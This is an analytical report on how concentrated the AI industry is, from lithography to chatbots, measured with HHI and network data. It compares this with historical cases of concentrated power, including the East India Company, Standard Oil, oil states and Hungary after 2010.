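How concentrated AI looks depends on which layer of the industry one measures. ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, while dozens of companies develop language models. The US threshold for high concentration is 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). In Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026, which come mainly from market trackers, models and cloud services fall below that threshold and the chipmaking stages are above it.

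Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the most detailed public estimates of who owns AI chips. The table's chip shipment figures come from Voronoi's graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* and probably originate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which covers the same five chipmakers. The last two rows use estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company, and Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

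| Layer | Latest share | Date and source | HHI | Is concentration rising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography for advanced chips | ASML, 100% | July 2026, Akimitsu | 10,000 | Already at the maximum |
| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | 2021 or earlier, Akimitsu | No figure | Unclear |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 2025, TrendForce | 8,100 | Unclear |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest firm, 57% | 2025, Counterpoint Research | 4,174 | Unclear |
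| AI chips, by value | Nvidia, 83% | Early 2026, Stead and Hobbs | No figure | Perhaps falling |
| AI chips, by computing power | Nvidia, 65.5% | Late 2025, Voronoi | About 4,800 | Unclear |
| Cloud services | Top three, 63% | 2025, Synergy Research Group | 1,410 | Unclear |
| Ownership of AI compute | Five US companies, 71% | Late 2025, Epoch AI | At least 1,150 | Yes |
| Model use through OpenRouter | Largest firm, 19% | July 2026, OpenRouter | 1,149 | Unclear |
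| Visits to chatbot websites | ChatGPT, 64.5% | January 2026, Similarweb | About 4,650 | Falling |
| Companies' spending on models | Anthropic, 40% | 2025, Menlo Ventures | About 2,800 | Little change |

### From lithography to AI chips

The fabrication figure is the least reliable in the table. Akimitsu presents Taiwan's 92% as a 2025 figure but takes it from a study published in 2021, before TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. A customer that found another factory to make its chips might still need TSMC to package them.

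SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. The largest has 57% of the market, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 4,174 implies that the other two have a little over a fifth each.

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends heavily on what one counts. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives 90% for 2023, a figure it takes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements. Akimitsu gives 86%, and Stead and Hobbs give 83% by value for early 2026. These differences could reflect a slow decline or just different definitions of the market. Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped in late 2025 was 65.5%, and Google's was about 22%. Nvidia's share is probably lower by this measure partly because Google uses many of its chips in its own data centres, where they add computing power but aren't recorded as sales.

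These figures are also estimates. Epoch AI notes that chipmakers seldom disclose exact sales, so it estimates Nvidia's and AMD's from their revenue. A shift of business from Nvidia to Google would lower the HHI for AI chips without weakening TSMC, which makes chips for both.

### Who owns compute, and who uses it?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held around a quarter. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, which measured the change consistently. They imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at least about 1,150, the value if the other four companies had equal shares. Ownership may not be highly concentrated by merger standards, but it is becoming more concentrated.

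About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself. The other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia, which gives Nvidia more leverage over them than over Google.

Cloud revenue is an imperfect substitute for these figures because it includes ordinary data storage and leaves out chips that a company keeps for its own use. The OECD, again citing BIS economists, puts the combined share of the three largest cloud providers at 74% in 2023, while Synergy puts it at 63% in 2025. Different definitions could explain all of this apparent fall.

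Companies that own AI chips also don't always decide how to use them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. But it reports that OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. A developer that rents chips decides what to train on them until the contract ends. The owner can then raise the price or use the chips for its own models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extends the usage estimates to five leading developers.

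### Models and the people who use them

Development is the least concentrated layer when measured by the number of models released. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of about 490 for the organisations that released frontier models in 2025, and it has stayed near 500 for several years. Use is more concentrated, with an HHI of 1,149, but that figure comes only from OpenRouter, a platform that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through a single account. OpenRouter therefore attracts people who switch easily between models, and its data excludes use of the ChatGPT app.

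ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87% in January 2025 to 64.5% a year later, while that of Google's Gemini rose from about 6% to 21.5%. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, fell from roughly 7,600 to 4,650. Use became less concentrated because it shifted towards Google, the company that owns the most compute.

Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of businesses' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The squares of the three shares add up to about 2,700 in 2023 and 2,800 in 2025, so the HHI barely changed even though Anthropic replaced OpenAI as the market leader.

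### Companies that work in several layers

*Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a BIS study (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), counts how many of five layers each company works in: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. It finds from annual reports that the large listed American AI companies worked in an average of two layers in the early 2000s and three or four more recently.

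These companies also invest in and buy companies in other layers. In 2020–24 they made nearly 70% of the deals in which an AI company invested in or bought a model developer, and about a third of such deals for application companies. The count excludes venture capital funds and weights a small minority stake the same as a takeover, so it indicates how widely these companies invest more than how much they control.

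*The AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, lists several causes of concentration, including high fixed costs, economies of scale and sometimes the strategic behaviour of dominant firms. Firms can also grow large because they are efficient. A company that designs chips for its own data centres avoids paying another chipmaker's profit margin and may pass some of the saving on to users.

### A map of 37,000 links

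In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) set out to record the connections between companies directly. They started with 36 model developers. For each developer and each month since November 2022, they ran Google searches that combined its name with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". They also searched three news sites.

Cen and colleagues used a language model to process more than 13,000 documents, each twice, and extract pairs of organisations and the type and direction of their relationship. They then merged different names for the same organisation and removed individual people, relationships that had ended or were purely competitive, and organisations that rarely appeared. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

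In a hand check of 50 random extractions, 45 were correct in every field checked, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could not be checked. This suggests the model invented few links, but it doesn't show how many the searches missed. The searches covered mainly English-language pages, and private contracts are absent.

To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues counted only the established links between companies and treated a company's share of those links as its market share. Their HHI runs from 0 to 1, so the table also shows it on the scale regulators use.

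| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of the top tenth | HHI, 0 to 1 | HHI, 0 to 10,000 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 0.020 | 200 | 51 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 0.054 | 540 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 0.036 | 360 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 0.026 | 260 | 38 |

Cen and colleagues call the network highly concentrated, although every HHI is far below 1,800. They cite its high Gini and a comparison with a network in which all companies have equally many links. Two links picked at random involve the same company 2% of the time in the real network, about 72 times as often as in the equal one (0.027%).

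That ratio depends heavily on how many small companies the searches find. It is only about 40 for compute and hardware, even though that part of the network has the highest HHI, because it has fewer companies. The Gini has the same weakness, as the example of the software market with 100 hobbyists showed.

The search design also raises the Gini. If every link joined one of 36 equally connected starting companies to one of 3,641 equally connected outsiders, the 36 would be 1% of the companies but hold half of the link ends. The Gini would then be 0.49, even though no starting company dominated the others. The actual Gini of 0.835 is well above that, so the search design does not explain all of the inequality.

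But the merger threshold doesn't suit the network either, because every link has two ends. If one company were at one end of every link, with thousands of small partners at the other, it would hold only half of the ends, and the network's HHI would be about 2,500, not 10,000. Cen and colleagues also think that weighting companies by revenue would probably give higher concentration.

The trend is less clear than the paper suggests. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share fell during 2023, then generally rose until June 2026. The effective number of companies also rose. Cen and colleagues cite all three increases as evidence of growing concentration, but a higher effective number means a lower HHI, which indicates less concentration. All three measures could have risen if many small companies joined the network while the largest lost some of their share.

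### What links can show about control

Press coverage strongly affects the count, because a relationship counts again in each month that a document mentions it. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment link in 48 months, a partnership link in 47 and a supply link in 39, so this pair accounts for at least 134 entries.

The count does not reflect the size of a deal. In February 2026, one report described an earlier plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and another described a coming deal of roughly $20 billion. Either would count as one link, as would a small software partnership.

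A company can also have few links but be very hard to replace. Cen and colleagues counted how many partners each company has outside its own cluster of closely connected companies. In compute and hardware, Nvidia has 165 and TSMC has 27, although Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its chips. ASML appears in none of the paper's rankings. TSMC came first on another of the paper's scores, which places suppliers above their customers. The direction of links is therefore a better guide to dependence than their number.

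The map is most useful for tracing chains of investments and purchases that market shares don't show. Microsoft invested in the Emirati company G42, which helped found the investment fund MGX, which invested in OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An investigator could then look up the contracts and voting rights behind each link.

### How long does a lead last?

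The OECD finds that no developer has kept the lead for long. It plots the best model available at each price and calls this line the "AI economic frontier". The number of developers with a model on the line rose from two to eight in three years, and most stays on it lasted only a few months. These eight are not necessarily all competing to make the most capable model, because a cheap model of modest quality can also be on the line. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

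Prices fell too, by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026 on the OECD's quality-adjusted index. A task can still cost more than it did before, because AI agents use far more tokens (units of text) per task than chatbots do. If a task now takes ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price per token, it costs twice as much.

Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge extra for having a better model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models often match expensive closed ones within a year, including Luke Emberson's 2025 estimate of an average lag of about three months. But researchers can usually measure the lag only from a model's public release. If a developer uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, the developer has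 had a ten-month lead.

Competing at the top is also getting more expensive. The OECD cites capital spending of $400 billion by the five largest American technology companies in 2025 and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Tom's Hardware later reported that just four of them planned to spend about $725 billion. Even a well-funded newcomer has to wait for capacity, while a company that already has power and chips can expand. Akimitsu notes that a typical new American power plant takes about five years to get a grid connection, compared with under two in 2008.

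Competing AI developers are less independent of each other than they look because they share suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, for example, but a long interruption at the chipmaker TSMC could hold back both. Partnerships with cloud companies could also make it harder for developers to switch providers, and they give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack, according to a 2025 study by US Federal Trade Commission staff cited in an earlier OECD report.

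In 2026 developers also withheld some of their strongest models or functions from the public. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Business Today reported that Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September.

Such limits have good safety reasons, since software that finds security holes can help attackers as well as defenders. But they also let the developer choose who gets the advantage. The OECD warns that selective access could favour large companies in cloud services, cybersecurity and finance. A big bank with early access could fix weaknesses in its systems months before a smaller competitor knew about them. Market shares based on public use would not reflect this advantage.

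The history of other industries is some reason to expect more concentration. Frost and colleagues cite research by Martin Beraja and Francisco Buera on a common life cycle, in which many firms compete intensely for a new market, then most leave and a few remain. AI's many developers and short leads are consistent with the early stage of that cycle, but also with an industry that stays competitive.

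### When do followers catch up?

Fogelson and colleagues argue that the gap between leaders and followers can shrink or persist, depending on how one measures ability. They compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows every year even for the developer on a fixed budget.

Suppose shared progress gives the fixed-budget developer four times as much effective compute each year. The other developer also quadruples its spending each year, so its effective compute grows 16-fold. Both start with models that make an error on 40% of steps, and every fourfold increase in effective compute halves the error rate. The last two columns show how many steps in a row each model has a 50% chance of completing without an error.

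| Year | Error rate, fixed budget | Error rate, growing budget | Gap in success per step | Task length, fixed budget | Task length, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 3 steps | 7 steps |
| 3 | 5% | 0.6% | 4.4 points | 14 steps | 111 steps |
| 5 | 1.25% | 0.04% | 1.2 points | 55 steps | 1,774 steps |

The follower catches up on success per step, which cannot exceed 100%, but the leader moves further ahead on task length, which has no upper limit. Both measures come from the same error rates. Real progress is much slower than in this example. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

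They prove that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit. On a measure with no upper limit and reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute. In the example, the two developers' compute after t years is 4ᵗ and 16ᵗ times the starting level. If both start from one unit, the logarithm of the second is always twice that of the first, so their values of log log C always differ by log 2.

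The right measure depends on what the user needs. A phone can now beat any human at chess, so a stronger chess engine adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. Similarly, a programmer who checks an AI system's work every hour will stop noticing differences between systems once nearly all of it is right. But a programmer who wants to hand over projects that last months would keep benefiting from the leader's extra spending.

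Convergence in AI models' test scores would not necessarily mean that power is spreading, because power over others often goes to whoever is ahead, even by a little. For example, if a government gives its whole contract to the developer of the best model, the leading developer can win every time even as the difference in quality approaches zero.

The argument also assumes that improvements in chips and algorithms reach everyone. Fogelson and colleagues accept that developers may keep discoveries secret, which would slow followers, and that spending will stop growing exponentially if revenue doesn't keep up. Even on a measure with a ceiling, the gap normally widens before it closes, as it does in the example's first year. If the gap takes a decade to close, the leader could use that time to entrench itself.

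### The United States, China and everyone else

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Each of the largest American owners held more than that. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* puts 10.8% of computing capacity in China and 77.6% in the United States. It uses a different Epoch AI dataset, which tracks where large groups of chips are located, and includes only the 482 of 786 groups whose location and performance are known.

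China looks much stronger when measured by models than by compute. Akimitsu reports that Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models in 2025 and American ones 68. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. These figures show that a country with little of the world's compute can produce many models that people use, but a count of releases gives a mediocre model the same weight as the best one.

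Model development is highly concentrated when classified by country instead of company. Akimitsu's HHI rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July. The full-year figure for 2025 is about 4,000, still well above the 2023 level.

Restrictions on chip exports are meant to preserve the American lead in AI. If Fogelson and colleagues are right, the restrictions could do this for uses where a more capable model is always more valuable, but would only delay China where a fixed level of capability is enough. For example, if a model needs to reach only a certain level to help someone carry out a cyberattack, less well-funded developers will probably reach that level too.

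China has leverage of its own further up the supply chain, where it produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States, after which prices outside China rose sharply. Akimitsu cites an estimate that plants processing bauxite and zinc could supply five times current gallium production if they installed equipment to recover it. Other countries could therefore reduce China's leverage without opening new mines, but they would have to pay for equipment that cheaper Chinese gallium might make unprofitable to run.

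Most other countries have neither large developers nor control of a chokepoint. The OECD estimates that AI investment in the United States in 2025 was more than twice that of its other members.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea hold essential parts of the AI supply chain, but none has a company among the leading model developers. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML agreed to invest €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral, for about 11% of its shares and an advisory role in its strategy. The deal links Europe's strongest chokepoint in the supply chain to its best-known model developer, but it doesn't give ASML control over Mistral or Mistral a say over who may buy ASML's machines.

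## What do past concentrations of power show?

Market shares and ownership links show who controls AI today, but not how easily anyone could loosen that control later. Past concentrations of power offer some evidence about this, because enough time has passed to see how they ended or changed.

| Case | Source of power | Who gained | What people could have measured | What checked or reversed it | How long that took |
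|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Trade, then taxes and an army | Shareholders and officials | Tax revenue, troops, MPs with shares | Parliament, then the Crown after a revolt | From 1765, 8 years to the first major law and 93 to the end of its rule |
| American railways | Control of routes | Financiers, but also farmers | Track by owner, freight rates | Federal limits on rates | About 30 years after the crash of 1873 |
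| Standard Oil | Refining and cheap transport | Its owners | Market share, prices | New rivals, then the Supreme Court | About 30 years |
| Oil states | Revenue from oil | Rulers and their supporters | Oil's share of state revenue | Institutions older than the oil, sometimes elections | Decades, where it happened at all |
| Britain's propertied voters | A vote tied to property | People with property | Share of men who could vote, top tax rates | Perhaps the need for soldiers | 2 years after conscription began |
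| Hungary after 2010 | Two-thirds of parliament | The ruling party and its allies | Seats, appointments, democracy scores | An election | 16 years |

### The East India Company

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. It won battles in eastern India in 1757 and 1764, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda writes that the company minted coins, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, around twice the size of Britain's.

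The East India Company's shareholders hoped for higher dividends, and its officials, some of modest origins, came home with enormous fortunes. Talking Points Memo compares these officials, known as "nabobs", with today's technology billionaires. The money for both the dividends and the fortunes came from the people of Bengal. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million of them, and possibly as many as ten million, and Mukunda writes that the Company raised taxes during the famine.

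Someone in London could have measured much of this. Robert Clive, who governed Bengal for the East India Company, told its directors in 1765 to expect a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. According to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons in the 1770s held shares in the Company or received money from it. Anyone with £500 of stock had one vote at shareholders' meetings, and owning more brought no more votes, although large owners got round the rule by lending stock to friends. A voting power index would therefore have been reassuring, because it would have shown votes widely spread among shareholders and left out Bengal's taxpayers, who had no vote.

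Parliament restrained the Company even though many members had a stake in it. The World's *Company and State Part I* (2022) explains that the Company provoked Parliament by claiming Bengal's taxes without giving the Crown a share. In *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, Srivastava used records of 16,740 meetings of managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, and found that the Company first treated its authority as a privilege from Crown and Parliament, and later as its own right. Letters took months to reach London, so officials in India had great freedom to act, but she writes in ProMarket that the directors in London came to share the officials' view of the Company's authority.

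Parliament got the chance to regulate the East India Company in 1772, when the Company ran short of money and asked for a public loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, limited its dividends and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which set up a supreme court in Calcutta and named the men who would govern Bengal. A 1784 law gave a government board authority over the Company's directors on political and military matters. Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and all its trading in 1833.

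Taking power away from a company can concentrate it somewhere else. In 1857 some of the East India Company's Indian soldiers mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. Britain suppressed it, then took over the Company's territory and army in 1858. Indians did not gain control of their government until British rule ended in 1947.

### Railways after the crash

American railway companies borrowed heavily to build, and many failed in the financial panics of 1873 and 1893. Financiers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised the bankrupt lines and combined them. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

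If those groups had been equal in size and every other owner tiny, the national Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would have been about 635, far below today's American threshold of 1,800. But a farmer whose town had only one line still faced a monopoly.

Railway owners still kept less of the gains than their position suggests. Kshirsagar points out that railways charged by weight and distance, could not tell which farms were most profitable, and faced high barriers to farming themselves. Farmers who could now reach distant markets specialised in particular crops, bought machinery, and kept much of the resulting gain. Many railways struggled to pay their debts even after consolidating.

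Railways also had political power that mileage does not measure. The historian Richard White told Derek Thompson that railways created modern political lobbying and bought much of Congress. Congress still passed a law to regulate them in 1887, but Kshirsagar notes that regulators could not enforce its main limits for nearly two more decades.

### Standard Oil and its owners

According to *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019), John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil grew from about 4% of the American petroleum industry to 90% during the 1870s, mainly because of its deals with railways. In the early 1870s several railways planned to give a chosen group of refiners discounts on their own shipments and payments on their competitors' shipments. Oil producers protested so fiercely that the railways never carried out the plan. But for several months it looked likely to go ahead, and Rockefeller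 used that time to buy out other refiners in Cleveland, many of whom thought his price too low.

The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* defends the company, arguing that a plan that never took effect can't explain a monopoly, and that railways commonly gave discounts to large customers because full trains cost them less per barrel. McGee (1958) also found little or no evidence for the popular story that Standard ruined its rivals by selling below cost. That finding doesn't contradict Lamoreaux's account, in which refiners sold because they believed the threat.

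A regulator watching prices would have had no warning about Standard Oil, because refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to under 10 cents during the 1870s. Lamoreaux writes that critics worried more about how Standard treated its rivals and about its influence on politics. In 1896 Standard gave $250,000 to a fund to defeat the Democratic candidate for president. When Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued the company, a Republican Party boss wrote to warn him that the case could hurt his career. Watson won in 1892, but Standard moved its legal home to New Jersey and kept its monopoly.

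Market share would have been a better warning, although it depends on which market one chooses.

| Market | Standard's share | What that share alone adds to the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| US industry, about 1880 | 90% | 8,100 |
| US refining, 1911 | Under 70% | Under 4,900 |
| World market, 1909 | 14% | 196 |

The 1911 figure comes from the Cato Institute, which attributes the decline to new oil fields and rivals such as Texaco and Gulf. The world figure comes from Bowdoin College, which argues that the relevant market was global because most of Standard Oil's business was overseas. The world figure is a reasonable measure of Standard's power over European buyers, who could choose Russian oil, but a poor measure of its power over an Ohio refiner who needed an American railway to carry his barrels.

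The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies. The same people owned them all. Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million to more than $900 million by the end of 1913, and ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911* concludes that the break-up did little for competition. In *Titan Agonistes*, Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues (2004) tested and rejected several explanations for his gains. They also found that the main events in the case had no unusual effect on shareholders' returns, and infer that investors expected the remedy to fail.

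Rockefeller's wealth is a measure of who benefited, but the break-up also changed who made decisions. Executives at Standard's headquarters had refused to build a plant for thermal cracking, a process that more than doubled the gasoline from a barrel of crude. Once Standard Oil of Indiana was independent, its managers approved the plant. The other successor companies later copied the process, and even Standard's competitors could license it.

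State laws seem to have done less. *Competitive Effects of State Antitrust Laws* (Schaller, 2025) uses censuses from 1850 to 1940 to compare manufacturing in the 39 states that passed such laws with manufacturing in states that had none. After a state passed a law, the number of factories rose by about 10%, but probably because existing firms expanded. Labour's share of income fell by about 4%, and by about 7% in industries with trusts. Schaller finds no fall in profits. One reason may be that a company operating across a country can often escape the law of a single state, as Standard's move to New Jersey suggests.

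### Does oil income hinder democracy?

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross published a comparison of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less cause to demand a say, and can pay for strong security forces. He also suggested that oil wealth may not bring the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

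Haber and Menaldo (2008), however, found no link between damage to a country's democracy and its dependence on oil and minerals in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. The 2011 version attributes earlier findings of a link to lasting differences between countries, which researchers had mistaken for effects of oil.

Suppose a kingdom scores 20 out of 100 for democracy both before and after it discovers oil, while neighbours without oil average 60. Comparing the kingdom with its neighbours suggests that oil lowered its score by 40 points, while comparing it with its own past suggests that oil had no effect. The second answer could also be wrong, because the kingdom might have become a democracy by now without oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over long periods, with data going back to 1800, and allowed for changes that affected all countries in a given year.

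Andersen and Ross (2012) reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. In the published version (2014), they accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s but find a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments there gained the power to take it themselves.

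A study that assumes one constant effect can easily miss such a change. Suppose oil had no effect on a country from 1920 to 1979, then lowered its democracy score by 20 points in every year from 1980 to 2006. The average effect over all 87 years would be only about 6 points, which a researcher might not be able to distinguish from chance.

Andersen and Ross's explanation seems more convincing because it accounts for both results and includes a mechanism. If the effect depends on whether a government receives the revenue, the intelligence curse should appear first in countries that can tax or own large AI companies, rather than where people use AI most.

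Oil revenue doesn't determine how a country turns out. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich countries whose economies did well. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969. Masi et al. (2024) find that income from resources such as oil weakens a state's ability to raise taxes, but not in countries whose institutions constrain the executive. Concentration of power can be reversed, but this can take decades. Mexico nationalised its oil in 1938, and the party that governed it for most of the century first lost the presidency in 2000.

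### Did mass armies win people the vote?

Before the First World War, about 40% of British men could not vote. Britain introduced conscription in January 1916, and in February 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Supporters argued that a country could not send men to the trenches and then refuse them a ballot. Swedish campaigners had made a similar demand with the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun".

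The sociologist Stanislav Andreski turned this idea into a measure in 1954. His military participation ratio is the share of a population that serves in the armed forces, and he expected societies with a high ratio to be more equal. But countries often widened the vote without conscription, or conscripted men long before giving them an equal vote. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 with a volunteer army, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. Prussia introduced conscription in 1814, but until 1918 it weighted votes by the taxes people paid. Japan conscripted men from 1873 and gave all adult men the vote only in 1925.

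Fear of revolution is a rival explanation. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European governments between 1820 and 1938 tended to widen the franchise after revolutionary events in other countries. The Russian revolution came just before Britain's reform of 1918, so we cannot separate the two causes in that case.

There is better evidence that mass armies led governments to tax the rich. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000 and found that top rates rose in countries that mobilised mass armies, while widening the vote had little effect. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think that governments which conscripted poor men's labour came under pressure to "conscript" rich men's wealth. Governments at war also need money urgently,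 so fairness to soldiers was probably not the only reason.

The decline of mass armies is more relevant to AI. Scheve and Stasavage, with Massimiliano Onorato, argued in 2014 that railways made mass armies possible because they could move and feed millions of men, and that guided weapons later made such armies less useful. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from anyone, but the top American income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988.

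If the dependence argument is right, people lose protection once the state no longer needs them. On this evidence, that prediction may hold better for taxes, which a legislature can change in an ordinary budget, than for the right to vote. But Britain and America still needed their citizens in other roles, so neither case shows what happens when several kinds of dependence disappear together.

### Hungary after 2010

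Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the party-list vote in Hungary's 2010 election and 68% of the seats, more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. Many of the steps that followed had some parallel in other democracies.

| Year | Step | Why it could look ordinary | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Parliament stopped the Constitutional Court reviewing most budget and tax laws | Parliaments usually control budgets | The government could impose taxes with little review |
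| 2011 | Parliament cut judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 | Many professions retire people in their sixties | Senior posts fell vacant |
| 2011 | A new electoral law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 | A smaller parliament costs less | The leading party gained extra seats |
| 2018 | Owners gave over 400 media outlets to one foundation | Private owners may give away property | A large pro-government group came under common control |
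| 2021 | The government moved universities to foundations | Many countries have private universities | Boards that included Fidesz allies could outlast an election |
| 2023 | Parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office | Other countries monitor foreign influence | The office could investigate critics |

In 2012, the European Union's top court ruled that Hungary had unlawfully lowered its judges' retirement age. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) reports that in 2013 the government lifted the age limit for Constitutional Court judges to keep five it preferred. Lowering one limit and lifting the other both helped the governing party, Fidesz. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele warned in 2013 that governance checklists miss this kind of change. She called the result a "Frankenstate", a state put together from rules that worked acceptably in the countries they came from.

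Democracy scores registered Hungary's decline. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates liberal democracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score for Hungary fell from roughly 0.75 in 2009 to about 0.4 in 2019 and about 0.3 in 2024. V-Dem stopped classifying the country as a democracy from 2018, when most of the fall had already happened, so the classification showed the decline several years later than the score did.

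In Hungary's April 2026 election, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won two-thirds of the seats and ended 16 years of Fidesz government. The 2011 electoral law, which favours whichever party comes first, this time helped the opposition. In June parliament barred anyone who had been prime minister for eight years from returning to the office, which excludes Viktor Orbán, who had served for 20. Tisza denies that the rule is retroactive, according to Antena 3's *Ungaria limitează la opt ani mandatul de premier*. Parliament also abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office.

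LB.ua's *В Угорщині планують обмежити термін повноважень премєра до восьми років* (2026) reported a plan to return Hungary's university foundations, which hold state assets worth hundreds of billions of forints, to government control. In July, parliament voted 139 to 6 for a constitutional amendment removing the president, whom the previous parliament had elected, while Fidesz boycotted the session (KIRO 7, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). The amendment also restores the Constitutional Court's power to review budget laws (iDNES.cz, *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta*, 2026).

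Orbán's power was never entrenched, as Stead and Hobbs define the term. V-Dem's score reflected how unfair elections had become, but the opposition could still organise, and officials counted the votes and handed over the government.

However, replacing the people in charge did not by itself spread power out. Any party with the 133 of 199 seats needed to amend the constitution, whether Fidesz or Tisza, has 100% of the voting power on amendments. Human Rights Watch accepts that Magyar has a mandate to repair the damage but says his plans to remove the president and the head of the top court lack due process. His government gave the public five days to comment. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) describes the changes as dismantling what Fidesz left behind. In hindsight, the changes will look more like a step towards spreading power out if the next constitution also gives courts and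 smaller parties the means to stop Tisza.

### Looking for the cases that nobody remembers

These cases are famous because power concentrated, or because something dramatic undid it. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in 1990 how choosing cases by their outcome can produce false explanations. Suppose 100 companies dominate their markets, ten become entrenched, and nine of those ten had lobbied heavily. A historian who studied only those ten would see lobbying as a strong warning sign. But if 60 of the other 90 had lobbied just as heavily, only nine of the 69 heavy lobbyists (13%) became entrenched, compared with one of the other 31 companies (3%). Lobbying would still be worth watching, but most companies that lobbied heavily would not become entrenched.

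A better method compares each famous case with a similar one that turned out differently.

| Famous case | Comparable case | A possible reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| East India Company | The Levant Company, which traded with the Ottoman Empire from 1592 to 1825 and never ruled any of it | The Ottoman state was strong enough to keep its provinces |
| Standard Oil | US Steel, which made about two-thirds of American steel in 1901 and about half by 1920 without a break-up | Rivals could find ore and build mills |
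| Oil-rich autocracies | Norway | Democracy came before oil |
| Hungary after 2010 | Poland, where the governing party weakened the courts from 2015 and lost power in 2023 | The party never had enough seats to change the constitution |

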